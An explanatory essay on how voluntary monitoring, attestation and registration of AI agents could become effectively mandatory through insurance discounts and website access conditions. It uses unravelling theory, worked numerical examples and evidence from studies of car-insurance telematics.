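# How Voluntary Monitoring of AI Agents Could Become Mandatory Registration

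## What counts as effectively mandatory registration of an AI agent?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks on other systems with limited human supervision. People and firms use agents to compare prices, fill in forms, book travel and move money, mostly on systems that somebody else owns. The owners of those systems, and the insurers who pay when a task goes wrong, therefore have reasons to ask who is responsible for an agent and what it has been doing. Researchers and governments have proposed registering agents, giving them signed credentials and continually checking their behaviour.

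Registration of an AI agent is effectively mandatory when people may lawfully refuse it, but the consequences of refusing are so severe that almost nobody affected can. A voluntary scheme can reach that point without a law if insurers charge non-members much more, or if banks and websites turn them away. Incentive creep is the process by which prices and conditions of access move an optional scheme in that direction. Few laws require AI agents to be monitored or registered. *AI Identity* (2026), which compared the rules of five jurisdictions, found no federal law on AI identity in the United States.

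### One booking, four checks

Suppose a sales manager tells an agent to get her to Lisbon by Tuesday morning for under €400. She is the user, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The software company that runs the agent on its servers is the operator. If she had downloaded a model and run the agent on her own laptop, she would be both user and operator, with no company between her and the airline. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call a company that runs AI systems for others a "deployer". They point out that a deployer can see all of an agent's inputs and outputs, while a booking company sees only the requests that reach its website.

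Before anyone books anything, the software company wants insurance in case its agent buys forty tickets instead of one. An insurer quoting for that risk could ask for the agent's history of errors, a cap on its spending, or a continuous feed of its actions. Some of the data might come from what *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls oversight layers, which are systems that flag a doubtful action so that a person can reject it. An insurer could use the rejections to identify unreliable agents and design its cover accordingly.

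Then the agent reaches the airline's website. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, recommends that an organisation first check the operator's digital signature. The organisation would then check that the person's permission covers this exact purchase and has not expired. Finally, it would apply its own limits, such as a spending cap or a requirement that the person confirm again. The manager's bank could run the same checks on the payment. A state register would matter most if something looked wrong, because an official could look up the agent's number and find the person behind it.

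All of this assumes that the agent declares itself. Many agents work inside the user's own browser, so the airline receives the same cookies and account details it would get from the user. Loosemore advises treating a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, but no longer as proof that a human took the action.

### Registration, attestation and monitoring

Registration means entering an agent, or its operator or user, in a record that others can check. A basic entry shows little more than that the agent exists and who is responsible for it, and it stays until somebody removes it, possibly for years. Who can read it depends on the register. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which are meaningful only within one domain, from global ones that work anywhere on the internet, so a register may be one airline's list of approved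 agents or a national database. The name in it need not be public. Chan and colleagues, writing on infrastructure, compare registration to car number plates and suggest that only authorised parties might see the identity behind an agent. Some proposals require more than a name. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a scheme by Werbach in which basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier, while full registration adds a surety bond, which guarantees money to pay claims.

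Attestation is signed evidence of facts about an agent, such as who operates it, what software it runs or what it is allowed to do. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, defines several roles, including three central ones. An "Attester" produces evidence about itself, a "Verifier" checks that evidence against a policy, and a "Relying Party" uses the result to decide whether to deal with the Attester. In one example, a bank's system refuses to transact with a system that is not known to be in a good state.

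So the evidence goes to whoever is deciding, and it covers only a single moment. It can be out of date within minutes, which is one reason for credentials to expire quickly. According to *AI Identity*, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency wants organisations to authenticate agents with short-lived tokens. A signature also proves only who signed a claim, not whether the claim is true. The company TRUSTe sold privacy certificates to websites, often without checking their policies at all, and one analysis found the certified sites significantly less trustworthy than the uncertified ones.

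Monitoring is the ongoing collection of data on what an agent does, when someone other than its operator sees that data. A log that only the software company reads is ordinary record-keeping, but it becomes monitoring once the insurer gets a copy. Monitoring usually reveals the most of the three, since the data can include every flight the agent considered and every price it turned down.

Monitoring systems keep data for very different lengths of time. In their paper on visibility, Chan and colleagues distinguish real-time checks from activity logs. A real-time check can block a purchase without keeping any data. A log may have to be kept after the agent is no longer in use, because harm can surface late. The distinction is less clear in practice. According to the 2024 paper, Google's "no-logging" option for its language models still kept logs for 72 hours.

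Any one of these can exist without the others. An agent could have a number in a register and no way to prove that the number belongs to it. Arne Ansper of Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's e-government, raised that objection to his country's planned agent code in Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), saying that registration alone does not make an agent secure. An unregistered agent could carry a signed permission to spend €400 that does not name the manager. An airline could share a record of everything an unregistered, unsigned agent does on its site.

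Registers and signed credentials combine well. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a national register of special-purpose companies through which agents would transact. The register would list each company's owners and its management's public keys. An agent would sign its credential with the matching private key, and the other party would check the signature against the register in milliseconds.

Records also differ in whom or what they identify. Estonia's code would identify the user, while Loosemore's signature check identifies the operator. A record of the agent itself could identify the software, which thousands of customers may share, or one running copy of it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifying the copy, which it calls an instance and which is roughly one user's chat session. The ID consists of an identifier plus attributes, such as past incidents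 or safety certificates, and different parties could see different attributes. By blocking an instance, an airline can stop one faulty booking agent without shutting out all of the operator's customers, as blocking the operator would.

### A test with four parts

Whether a scheme has become effectively mandatory is partly a matter of judgement, but four quantities bear on it and somebody could measure each of them:

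1. the price gap, meaning how much more an outsider pays than a participant of the same risk for the same cover;
2. the share of useful services that will not deal with outsiders;
3. the existence of a workable alternative, judged by the extra money and time it takes to get the same result another way;
4. the share of affected parties who still refuse.

The price gap should be measured between agents of the same risk. If careless operators are the ones who stay out, they would pay more under any fair pricing, and only the rest of the gap is a charge for staying out. That charge should then be compared with what the agent earns. An extra €200 a year is trivial to a travel company but may end a hobbyist's project.

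Closed services should be weighted by how much they are used. Ten thousand blogs that block unregistered agents matter less to the Lisbon trip than one payment network that does. A gatekeeper is a firm or body, like that network, whose refusal shuts an agent out of a large share of useful activity. A service that limits unregistered agents without blocking them counts as partly closed. Chan and colleagues, in the paper on IDs, suggest that financial services could limit how many requests an agent without an ID may make, but insist that such agents should still get in. A scheme built that way stays voluntary as long as the limited access is usable.

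The manager can always book a single flight herself without registering an agent, but booking by hand isn't a workable alternative for a firm whose agents make thousands of bookings a week. She could also use an undeclared agent in her browser, but only until the airline learns to detect it or forbids it.

The refusal rate is the easiest of the four measures to misread, because few people refuse something they like. HTTPS, which encrypts web connections, became the norm without central enforcement, partly because its security benefits were widely known and partly because browsers began warning users away from sites that lacked it. Counting adopters cannot separate these two causes. Low refusal shows compulsion only when the other measures show that people lose a lot by refusing. The threshold for "almost nobody" refusing is also a judgement. One refuser in twenty would probably qualify, and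 one in three would not.

Whether registration is effectively mandatory can also depend on what an agent does. It might be unavoidable for agents that make payments but optional for agents that only read public pages, so a single national figure could obscure the difference.

### Discount, access condition, statute

A scheme can reach nearly everyone by three routes, and they put pressure on a refuser in different ways.

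When monitoring earns a discount, people who refuse it keep full access but pay more. Car insurance is the standard example. In telematics, a plug-in device, a phone app or the car itself records how someone drives, and insurers use the data to set premiums. The data can include mileage, time of day, location, hard braking and sharp cornering, according to *Telematics*, a page kept by NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators. American insurers began offering discounts linked to mileage in the late 1990s. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied a later programme in which a major insurer invited new customers to accept tracking for up to six months. Those who agreed got an immediate discount and the chance of lower premiums afterwards.

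That programme is voluntary under the four-part test. There was a price gap, but drivers who declined could still buy cover from this insurer or another. They had enough alternatives that the average customer could have saved $284 a year by switching to a competitor. Take-up was also low. A discount can still become a penalty for staying out if the price for everyone outside the programme starts to rise, a process economists call unravelling.

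An access condition is a requirement that an agent must meet before a website, bank, marketplace or payment network will deal with it. An operator who refuses to meet the condition cannot pay more to get access instead. A single gatekeeper can impose such a condition overnight, often for reasons that have little to do with safety in general. In the infrastructure paper, Chan and colleagues give the example of a man who used fake accounts to stream machine-made music on Spotify and collected millions of dollars in royalties. A platform facing that kind of fraud has a clear motive to require that every agent be traceable to a real person. Some operators are already preparing for such demands by having their agents sign their web traffic.

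An access condition would most affect users who run their own agents. The paper on IDs warns that without a simple way to issue credentials, these users could be locked out of services or forced to go through a company.

If a statute makes it unlawful to refuse registration, registration is mandatory and the four-part test isn't needed. The European Union has partly done this. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that it requires registration from providers of high-risk AI systems on a set list, which is a narrow class. But laws often work indirectly. A government could order banks to obtain IDs from any agent that makes a large payment. Users could still refuse registration, but their agents couldn't make those payments. Car insurance also combines legal compulsion with choice. Every state in Jin and Vasserman's data requires drivers to carry liability insurance. These laws don't require tracking,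 but they force drivers into a market where insurers reward it, and a discount is harder to ignore on a compulsory purchase than on an optional one.

### Why cars, and where the comparison breaks

Insurers want data on drivers for two reasons that also apply to AI agents. The first is adverse selection, in which higher-risk people tend to end up in a pool whose price does not reflect their risk. An operator may know that its booking agent is error-prone when the insurer does not, and if all operators are charged an average price, those with error-prone agents gain the most from buying insurance. The second is moral hazard, or taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss, as when an insured operator stops reviewing its agent's large purchases. In the lecture notes *Asymmetric Information*, Finkelstein (2025) sums up these problems as hidden types and hidden actions.

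Adverse selection and moral hazard are hard to tell apart from outside. *Selection and Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets* explains that if people with more cover make more claims, they may have known that they were risky, or they may have become careless once insured. Monitoring could help with both problems, and a case for requiring it depends on how much it helps with each.

Car insurance provides the best available evidence, because insurers have offered monitored and unmonitored cover side by side for years and researchers can see which drivers chose each. Jin and Vasserman had records on more than a million drivers and 50 million price quotes from one insurer and its rivals. AI agents are too new for comparable data to exist.

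But a driver with a bad record cannot become a different driver, whereas an operator can easily delete an agent and start another with the same inputs and memory, or run a thousand copies at once. Chan and colleagues concede in the paper on IDs that a user could break the link between an old instance and a new one by pasting the old inputs across. A safety record attached to an instance is therefore of little use to an insurer. The record has to attach to something that lasts, which in practice means the operator or the user, so registering agents tends to turn into registering the people behind them.

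An agent's actions can also reveal its user's affairs, which braking data rarely does. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) contrasts knowing that someone visited several airline websites with knowing that they asked an agent to find a cheap flight that suited a particular medical condition and would get them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Chan and colleagues warn in the visibility paper that if agents take over enough of daily life, information about them may be "tantamount" to information about their users. A discount on a monitored agent therefore has to compensate the sales manager for a much greater loss of privacy than a discount on a monitored car. If she is going to Lisbon to interview with a rival firm, she may refuse any discount an insurer would offer.

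## How can a voluntary offer leave no practical choice?

The sales manager loses little by refusing as long as most other people refuse too. Once the safest operators and users start to accept monitoring, those who decline look riskier, although nothing about them has changed. In this process, called unravelling, the best risks disclose first, which makes silence look bad and leads the next best to disclose too. Prices drive this process, and access conditions can drive a similar one, in which a website loses less by turning away unregistered agents as more agents register.

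### Why silence looks bad

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) examines whether a seller with no competitors could mislead buyers by keeping quiet. Suppose the seller offers boxed apples, and buyers know that a box holds at most 100 and that the seller has counted them. The seller can be vague but cannot lie, because anyone can count the apples afterwards and claim on a guarantee. If the seller promises "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller promises nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty.

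The argument depends on every seller being able to state the exact quality and get a matching price. Suppose the sellers of a full box and a half-full box gave the same vague description. Buyers would pay something in between, so the seller with the full box would do better to state the exact amount. Sellers of different quality therefore can't share a description for long, and buyers end up knowing the quality of every box. Grossman thought this reasonably obvious where sellers compete. The more surprising result was that a monopolist could not hide its quality either, even from customers who would never come back.

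Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one but cannot falsify any. The buyer's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. This works if communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something.

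An insurer quoting for a booking agent is in much the same position as Milgrom's buyer. It knows the software company has error logs, and it can ask why the company won't show them.

### Five operators and one insurer

Suppose an insurer covers equal numbers of five kinds of operator, whose agents cause expected losses of €10, €20, €30, €40 and €50 a year. The insurer cannot tell them apart and breaks even, so it charges everyone the average, €30. Then it offers monitoring. Operators that accept pay a premium equal to their own expected loss, and those that decline pay the average expected loss of all who decline. Assume that operators know their own risk, that they all have to buy full cover, that monitoring measures risk perfectly, and that monitoring does not make anyone more careful.

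| Round | Expected losses of those still silent | Premium for staying silent | Premium saved if the best of them discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €10, €20, €30, €40, €50 | €30 | €20 |
| 2 | €20, €30, €40, €50 | €35 | €15 |
| 3 | €30, €40, €50 | €40 | €10 |
| 4 | €40, €50 | €45 | €5 |
| 5 | €50 | €50 | €0 |

If disclosure is free, every operator in the table except the €50 one ends up disclosing. The €10 operator discloses and leaves the pool to save €20, which raises the premium for everyone else to €35. The €20 operator can then save €15 by leaving, and the others follow in turn. The €50 operator gains nothing by disclosing, but as the only one still silent, it can be identified anyway.

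If disclosure has a cost, in staff time, software or lost privacy, an operator discloses only if the saving in the last column exceeds that cost. At a cost of €8, the savings of €20, €15 and €10 are large enough but the saving of €5 isn't, so three kinds of operator disclose and the other two pay €45. At a cost of €12, the chain stops one round earlier, with two kinds disclosing and the other three paying €40. At €25, no operator discloses and everyone continues to pay €30.

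Adding the cost of disclosure to the premium shows who gains and who loses:

| Expected loss | No scheme, or disclosure costs €25 | Disclosure is free | Disclosure costs €8 | Disclosure costs €12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | €30 | €10 | €18 | €22 |
| €20 | €30 | €20 | €28 | €32 |
| €30 | €30 | €30 | €38 | €40 |
| €40 | €30 | €40 | €45 | €40 |
| €50 | €30 | €50 | €45 | €40 |
| All five | €150 | €150 | €174 | €174 |

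When disclosure costs €8, the €40 operator's bill rises by half, even though the operator is no riskier than it was before the offer. The €30 operator accepts monitoring voluntarily, because €38 is less than the €40 it would pay by staying silent at that point. But it paid €30 before the scheme existed, so it would be wrong to count it as a satisfied volunteer.

The five together also pay €24 more than before, the cost of three disclosures at €8 each. Losses haven't fallen, because the example assumes that monitoring doesn't make anyone more careful. If monitoring did change people's behaviour, rather than only sorting them, the total they pay could fall.

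Where the chain stops depends partly on whether monitoring starts as the default. Suppose the insurer had monitored everyone from the first day, at the same cost of €8. The €50 operator would drop out, since it would pay €58 with monitoring and €50 without. The €40 operator would stay, since it would pay €48 with monitoring and €50 without. Starting with monitoring as the default can therefore keep in operators who would never have joined voluntarily, and here it means that four kinds of operator disclose instead of three, with the same costs and risks.

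In the example, when disclosure costs €8, participants pay an average premium of €20 and outsiders pay €45, but most of that €25 gap reflects real differences in risk. By staying out, the €40 operator pays a premium only €5 higher than it would with monitoring, and the €50 operator pays €5 less.

### Discounts, surcharges and control over data

The insurer could advertise those prices as a standard premium of €45 with up to €35 off for monitored operators, or as a premium of €10 with surcharges for a weaker record and a €35 surcharge for having no record. Every operator would pay the same either way.

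The scheme hurts outsiders if it raises their price above what they would have paid without it. When the €10 operator leaves the pool, it saves €20, and the remaining four each pay €5 more, or €20 in total. An insurer that breaks even has to make up the lost €20 somewhere. It can avoid raising outsiders' prices only if monitoring reduces losses, its owners accept less profit, or it wins safe customers from a rival, whose own pool then becomes riskier.

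Whether companies describe a price difference as a fee or a discount still matters politically. *Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) describes American car rental companies that used trackers to charge customers a fee for misusing a car. Customers sued, and California and New York restricted the trackers. Peppet thinks it quite possible that nobody would have sued if the companies had described the same pricing as a discount for good behaviour.

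In his article, Peppet extended unravelling from the sale of goods to personal privacy, an application he credits to the judge Richard Posner. Firms used to sort people by searching credit files and public records, which were often wrong. Cheap sensors and digital records now let people prove things about themselves, so firms can offer them money to do it. People with good records accept, and refusing becomes a reason for suspicion. A company installing iris scanners in León, Mexico, expected everyone to join eventually. One of its executives said that opting out "actually puts more of a flag on you" than taking part.

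Most privacy proposals of the time aimed to give people more control over their data. Peppet argues that this control cannot stop unravelling and even makes it possible, because only people who control a record can hand it over, and others can draw conclusions about those who refuse. One of Peppet's students was frustrated to learn that another woman was telling every potential employer that she did not want children in the next five years. The disclosure was voluntary, but it put pressure on every other woman applying.

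Sometimes an insurer treats a customer's willingness to be monitored as a signal in itself, even if it never sees the data. AnPac, for example, gave a discount to families who fitted a tracker to a teenager's car, although only the parents received the data. An insurer could similarly reward a software company for letting an outside auditor see its agents' logs, even if the insurer never read them.

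Peppet compares several kinds of legal rule that might stop the process. A rule that forbids insurers to ask for logs would do little in the five-operator example, because the €10 operator would send them anyway. Forbidding operators to share their logs would work better, but Peppet doubts that American law could stop people from disclosing information about themselves, though it does stop banks from publicising their examination results. The remaining option is to bar insurers from using the information, as a 2008 American law does for genetic information. Such a rule would keep everyone's premium at €30, so the €10 operator would pay three times its expected loss every year, and Peppet expects people in that position to fight the rule.

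Frank Pasquale (2012), reviewing the article for Jotwell, a journal that recommends legal scholarship, suggested reducing what people stand to lose. For instance, people have less reason to worry about health privacy when insurers cannot deny anyone cover. The equivalent for AI agents would be to guarantee unregistered agents a minimum level of access.

### Why the chain often stops early

Full disclosure is rare in real markets, and Peppet lists several reasons, the simplest of which is cost. Sellers on the car auction site eBay Motors readily posted photographs, which are cheap to provide and easy for a buyer to check on delivery, but disclosed less when disclosure was more expensive. For the operator of an AI agent, the biggest drawback may be that a full activity log could expose its customers' affairs.

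Some facts are also impossible to prove. An operator that started last month has no record to show, and it can't easily prove that. An insurer that hears nothing from it can't tell a beginner from a company hiding a bad year, so it can't safely assume the worst. Peppet thinks this limit matters little for people, because an insurer knows that drivers know how they drive. It should matter more for agents, since many are new and operators can easily replace them.

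Some buyers do not read silence as bad news. The economist Alan Mathios found that before American law required nutrition labels, low-fat salad dressings consistently carried them and fattier ones did not. Shoppers could infer that an unlabelled dressing was fattier than the labelled ones, but not by how much, so they could not tell the fattiest dressings from the middling ones. Peppet replies that insurers are more sophisticated than shoppers. Unlike shoppers, insurers can also set a policy limit, which caps what the worst silent customer can cost them.

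Norms can also keep people from disclosing information. When American colleges made admission test scores optional, some women and African American applicants withheld respectable scores, perhaps because they shared the view that the test was unfair. Peppet doubts that norms will protect information that is worth money.

Laboratory evidence supports part of this list. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple game in which a sender chose whether to disclose private information and a receiver then had to act. They also asked both sides what they believed. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, contrary to the theory, which predicts that silence gains them nothing. Silence did help them, because many receivers were too trusting about what they had not seen. Senders who expected gullible receivers withheld more, and on average their expectations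 were accurate.

Jin and colleagues found this in the absence of repeated feedback. A person buying an unfamiliar product gets little feedback, but an insurer gets a great deal, because silent customers who turn out to be bad risks send it claims. Their finding is therefore good evidence that unravelling may start slowly, but weaker evidence that it will still be stalled once insurers have a few years of claims against AI agents.

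A taste for privacy is harder for an insurer to overcome by learning more. Lin (2021), in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, distinguished two reasons for withholding data. An intrinsic preference is a dislike of sharing data, regardless of the consequences. An instrumental preference is a wish to avoid the worse deal that sharing it would bring. If people had only instrumental preferences, those who withheld data would have something to hide.

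Lin recruited people from an online panel to answer a survey about smartwatches, which also asked for their income, age, number of children and other personal details. They learned only afterwards that a (fictitious) smartwatch manufacturer wanted the answers, and they chose which items to share. Because the survey came first, Lin knew the answers even of those who refused to share them. Each item shared added one percentage point to the chance of winning a gift card. For one group that was the whole reward, so any reluctance to share was intrinsic. Another group learned that people with high incomes and plans to buy a digital device would get a better chance of winning, and others would get a worse one. Lin used the difference between the groups to measure instrumental preferences.

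After cleaning, the data covered 2,583 people. With no payment and no instrumental incentive, 36% shared their income and 29% shared information about their children. With a payment of about 33 cents an item, those figures rose to 56% and 53%. Lin estimated that the average intrinsic value of an item ranged from $0.14 for gender to $2.37 for information about children, though individual valuations varied widely. The average price for a whole demographic profile was $10.34, but a company that wanted a representative set would have had to pay $29.72 a person.

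In Lin's study, people's refusal to share data revealed little about what they were withholding. In the group where high earners gained from disclosure, the incomes that people shared did not differ detectably from the incomes of all participants (p = 0.29). Richer participants had more to gain by sharing their income, but they also disliked sharing it more, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. This explanation is less certain than the result, because Lin elsewhere describes people with a high intrinsic preference for privacy as less wealthy. Likely buyers of a device were more inclined to share their purchase plans, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.065).

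These sums were small, but the facts were not very sensitive, and members of a survey panel are probably more willing than most people to answer questions. Agent logs reveal more, so the intrinsic values should be higher for them.

One privacy-minded group can have a large effect on the five operators. Suppose the €10 operator books travel for hospital patients and will not share its logs at any realistic price, while disclosure costs the others €8. The €20 operator still leaves the pool to save €10. The pool now contains the €10, €30, €40 and €50 operators, and its average loss is €32.50. The €30 operator would save only €2.50 by disclosing, so it stays, and no one else leaves. One kind of operator discloses instead of three, and silence costs €32.50 instead of €45. The €10 operator pays €22.50 more than its own expected loss to keep its logs private, and unintentionally lowers the price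 for the others that stay silent.

### When websites refuse instead of charging

An operator cannot pay to avoid an access condition, so access requires a different model, with one rule for operators and another for sites.

An operator registers when s × V > c, where V is the yearly value of the business its agents do, s is the share of that business at services that demand registration, and c is the yearly cost of registering, including any loss of privacy. If a travel company's agents bring in €100,000 a year and registering costs it €500, it registers once more than 0.5% of that business is at services that demand registration. A hobbyist whose agent is worth €200 a year and whose registration cost is €50 registers only when the share exceeds 25%. Large operators therefore register first. Since they also send most of the traffic, registered agents can account for most visits while most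 small operators remain unregistered.

A site refuses unregistered agents when it expects to lose more money from their visits than it earns. Suppose agents make 100,000 visits to an airline's site in a year. Of these, 99,000 are good and earn the airline €2 each, and 1,000 are bad and cost it €50 each in fraud and cleanup. Assume for now that every bad visit comes from an unregistered agent, that the airline can tell registered agents from unregistered ones at no cost, and that an agent it refuses never returns.

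When nobody has registered, unregistered agents bring in €198,000 and cost €50,000, so the airline would lose money by refusing them. When half of the good visits come from registered agents, the unregistered ones still bring in €99,000. At three quarters, they bring in €49,500, which is less than the €50,000 they cost, and the airline starts to refuse them. The airline breaks even when the registered share of good visits is 1 − 50,000/198,000, or about 75%.

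Bad visits have risen from 1% to 3.9% of unregistered traffic, although there are still 1,000 of them and no agent has behaved any worse. As with the insurer's pool, the group looks worse only because good members have left it.

The 75% is sensitive to the assumptions:

- If half of the bad visits come from agents that have managed to register, refusing the rest prevents less harm, and the tipping point rises to about 87%.
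- If the airline can limit the damage from a bad visit to €10, for instance by capping what an unregistered agent may buy, the tipping point rises to about 95%.
- If half of the good visitors it refuses would register and come back, refusal costs it half as much, and the tipping point falls to about 50%.
- If a bad visit costs €500 instead of €50, as it might at a bank, the site refuses unregistered agents from the start.

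The assumption about returning visitors matters most for gatekeepers. If three quarters of the refused visits would come back registered, the airline loses only €49,500 by refusing all unregistered visits on the first day, and it avoids €50,000 of harm. A small shop cannot count on that many to return, but a dominant payment network probably can. Such a network can therefore make registration spread by requiring it before it is common.

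When sites and operators respond to each other, the market can settle into one of two states. If nobody registers, ordinary sites have no reason to refuse anyone, and operators have no reason to register. If nearly everyone registers, most sites refuse unregistered operators, so an operator registers if its business is worth more than the cost of registering and otherwise gives up the business.

An insurance discount could move the market from admitting unregistered agents to refusing them. Suppose that insurers' monitoring also puts an agent on the register, and that each of the five kinds of operator sends a fifth of the good visits. When disclosure costs €8, 60% of good visits come from registered agents, and sites like the airline's stay open to unregistered ones unless more than about 37% of the visits they refuse would return. When disclosure is free, four kinds of operator disclose,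 the registered share rises to 80%, and the sites start to refuse unregistered agents. A modest cut in the cost of disclosure can therefore make registration a condition of access, even if no insurer asked for that. If the insurers later withdrew the discount, registration would not fall much, because operators would by then be registering to keep their business.

### What the two models predict

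If unravelling happens through prices, insurers' records should show the safest customers joining first and the average risk of new participants rising as the scheme grows. Premiums for customers who stay out should rise with participation, even if their own risk has not changed. Participation should stop growing when the next customer would save less by joining than monitoring costs them.

If participation grows while outsiders' prices stay flat, something other than higher prices for outsiders is funding the discount, perhaps savings from fewer accidents. If participation stays low for many years although joining would save people money, disclosure costs or a preference for privacy are probably keeping them out. Claims data can help show why people refuse. If refusers are no riskier than participants of the same age and history, their silence is as uninformative about risk as silence was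 about income in Lin's experiment, and an insurer has no actuarial reason to penalise it. The comparison has to allow for any extra care that monitoring induces in participants. Car insurance has run long enough to provide much of this evidence.

Tipping should look more abrupt when it happens because services refuse access to unregistered agents. Services that lose the most from a bad visit relative to what they earn from a good one should refuse first, so banks and payment firms should do so before publishers. Registration should jump after a large service starts refusing unregistered agents, with the biggest operators registering first, and it should stay high even if the original inducement disappears. Abuse should make up a growing share of unregistered traffic, while the total amount of abuse stays about the same. A site that refuses unregistered agents while their visits are still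 clearly profitable doesn't fit the model and probably has some other motive, such as keeping customers away from a rival's agent.

The order of events helps distinguish the two causes. If outsiders' premiums rise before registration does, prices are the more likely cause. If registration rises while those premiums stay flat, the more likely cause is that services have begun to refuse outsiders.

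## Does monitoring make drivers safer or only sort them?

In the best-documented American programme, monitoring both made drivers safer and identified those who were already safe, and the change in driving was the larger effect. Arguments for tracking drivers often fail to separate the claims that it changes how people drive, that it reveals who was already safe, and that it leaves society better off. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a programme could identify safe drivers perfectly without preventing any crashes, as in the five-operator example. It could also prevent crashes and still leave drivers worse off, if insurers kept the savings or drivers hated being watched.

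### How one insurer ran its programme

Jin and Vasserman studied new customers of one large insurer in 22 states between 2012 and 2016, before and after it introduced monitoring. They kept only policies with one driver and one car, so that the person buying the policy was the person driving. They counted liability claims, which arise when a policyholder is at least partly to blame for an accident involving someone else. The average customer filed about one every ten years.

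A new customer decided whether to enrol before seeing any prices. The insurer named the habits it would penalise (high mileage, night driving, speeding and harsh braking) but did not explain how they affected the discount. Anyone who enrolled got a discount on the first six months, which averaged 4.6% in the three states that Jin and Vasserman modelled in detail. The insurer posted them a device to plug into the car, which had to record 100 to 150 days of driving. It beeped at penalised manoeuvres, and drivers could look up their trips online. At the first renewal, the insurer adjusted the premium to reflect the driver's score. The average adjustment was a discount of about 7%, which carried over to later renewals. The insurer could raise the premium for a bad score but rarely did. Rival insurers never saw the scores.

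Most customers turned the offer down. About 10% to 20% completed the programme, depending on the state and the year. Of those who started, 27% dropped out, nearly all during a two-month grace period in which the insurer told them their projected discount.

Many of the people who declined would have saved money by enrolling. From drivers' choices, Jin and Vasserman estimated that the average driver would accept monitoring only if they expected to gain at least $93, or 12% of a year's premium. The $93 reflects concern about privacy, but also the effort of driving carefully, the nuisance of fitting a device and any misunderstanding of the offer, and the data cannot separate these.

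### Safer driving and safer drivers

Enrolled drivers might have fewer claims than unenrolled drivers because monitoring makes them more careful, or because safer drivers choose to enrol. To separate the two effects, Jin and Vasserman compared the same drivers' claims during and after monitoring, which stopped after the first period. They then subtracted any change over the same months among drivers who never enrolled. If the device was making people more careful, their claims should rise once it was removed.

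During the first six months, enrolled drivers averaged 0.014 fewer liability claims than unenrolled drivers with the same characteristics. When monitoring ended, 0.009 of that gap disappeared and 0.005 remained. About 64% of the gap therefore came from changed behaviour, and the rest from safer drivers enrolling.

Claims were 23% lower during the monitored period than after it. The device ran for only 142 days on average, so Jin and Vasserman estimated that a full six months of monitoring would cut claims by 29.5%. They round this to 30%, the same headline figure as in their June 2019 draft.

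The 30% estimate applies to volunteers who finished. When Jin and Vasserman included everyone who started, the estimated effect was larger, so leaving out the dropouts does not seem to have inflated it. The people who never enrolled are a bigger problem, because they may be less able to change how they drive, and Jin and Vasserman decline to extrapolate to much higher participation. The study therefore offers the least evidence about the people who would join last if an optional scheme gradually became mandatory in effect.

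Claims are a rare and indirect sign of how someone drives. *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2017) measures driving directly, using daily sensor data from a major American insurer. The insurer offered new customers a plug-in device for up to 26 weeks, and about 30% of 135,540 customers accepted. That rate is higher than Jin and Vasserman's partly because it includes people who later dropped out. Participants earned permanent discounts averaging 12%, and the insurer never imposed a surcharge for bad driving.

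After six months, participants were braking hard an estimated 21% less often but driving just as far. One would expect this if people make the easy changes first, since braking earlier takes little effort, whereas driving less means giving up trips.

The raw averages fell from 5.5 hard brakes a day in the first week to fewer than three in the last, but about 35% of participants left early, and heavier brakers were more likely to leave. Soleymanian and colleagues therefore followed the same drivers from week to week. They estimated that these drivers braked hard 0.61 fewer times a day in week 26, which would be a fall of only 11% from the first-week average, though the exact size of the improvement is still uncertain.

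Drivers improved more in states with no-fault insurance rules, where premiums are usually higher and a percentage discount is therefore worth more. Soleymanian and colleagues take this as a sign that drivers responded to the money as well as the beeping. The evidence is only suggestive, since those states may differ in other ways.

Monitoring also revealed much about drivers' risk. Jin and Vasserman sorted the drivers who completed monitoring into five groups by score and followed their claims for the next six months, when nobody was monitoring them. The best group filed 60% fewer claims than people who had declined monitoring, and the worst group filed 40% more. Insurers could not have got this information from their usual records. Soleymanian and colleagues found no significant correlation between a driver's monitoring score and the insurance score the company calculated from age, driving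 history and similar facts.

The volunteers in Soleymanian and colleagues' data looked slightly riskier on paper than the drivers who declined monitoring. They were 39 years old on average, compared with 49, and their ordinary premiums were a little higher. Jin and Vasserman's volunteers were safer than other people who looked the same on paper. Together, these findings suggest that monitoring appealed most to people whom conventional pricing overcharged, such as careful young drivers.

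Refusing monitoring is therefore a real but weak sign of risk in car insurance. Jin and Vasserman estimate that safer drivers mind monitoring less, so the financial motive and the taste for privacy reinforce each other among drivers, whereas in Lin's experiment they worked against each other.

### Does the improvement last?

There is little sign that drivers stay safer after monitoring ends. Jin and Vasserman's 30% measures only the improvement that vanished when monitoring stopped. Their method would have counted any drivers who learned lasting habits as people who were safe all along. They checked for this using drivers' earlier speeding violations and found no evidence of learning.

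Soleymanian and colleagues found that hard braking stopped falling after about six weeks and did not rise again before the device was removed. But they had no driving data from before or after the programme, so their study cannot show whether people relapsed.

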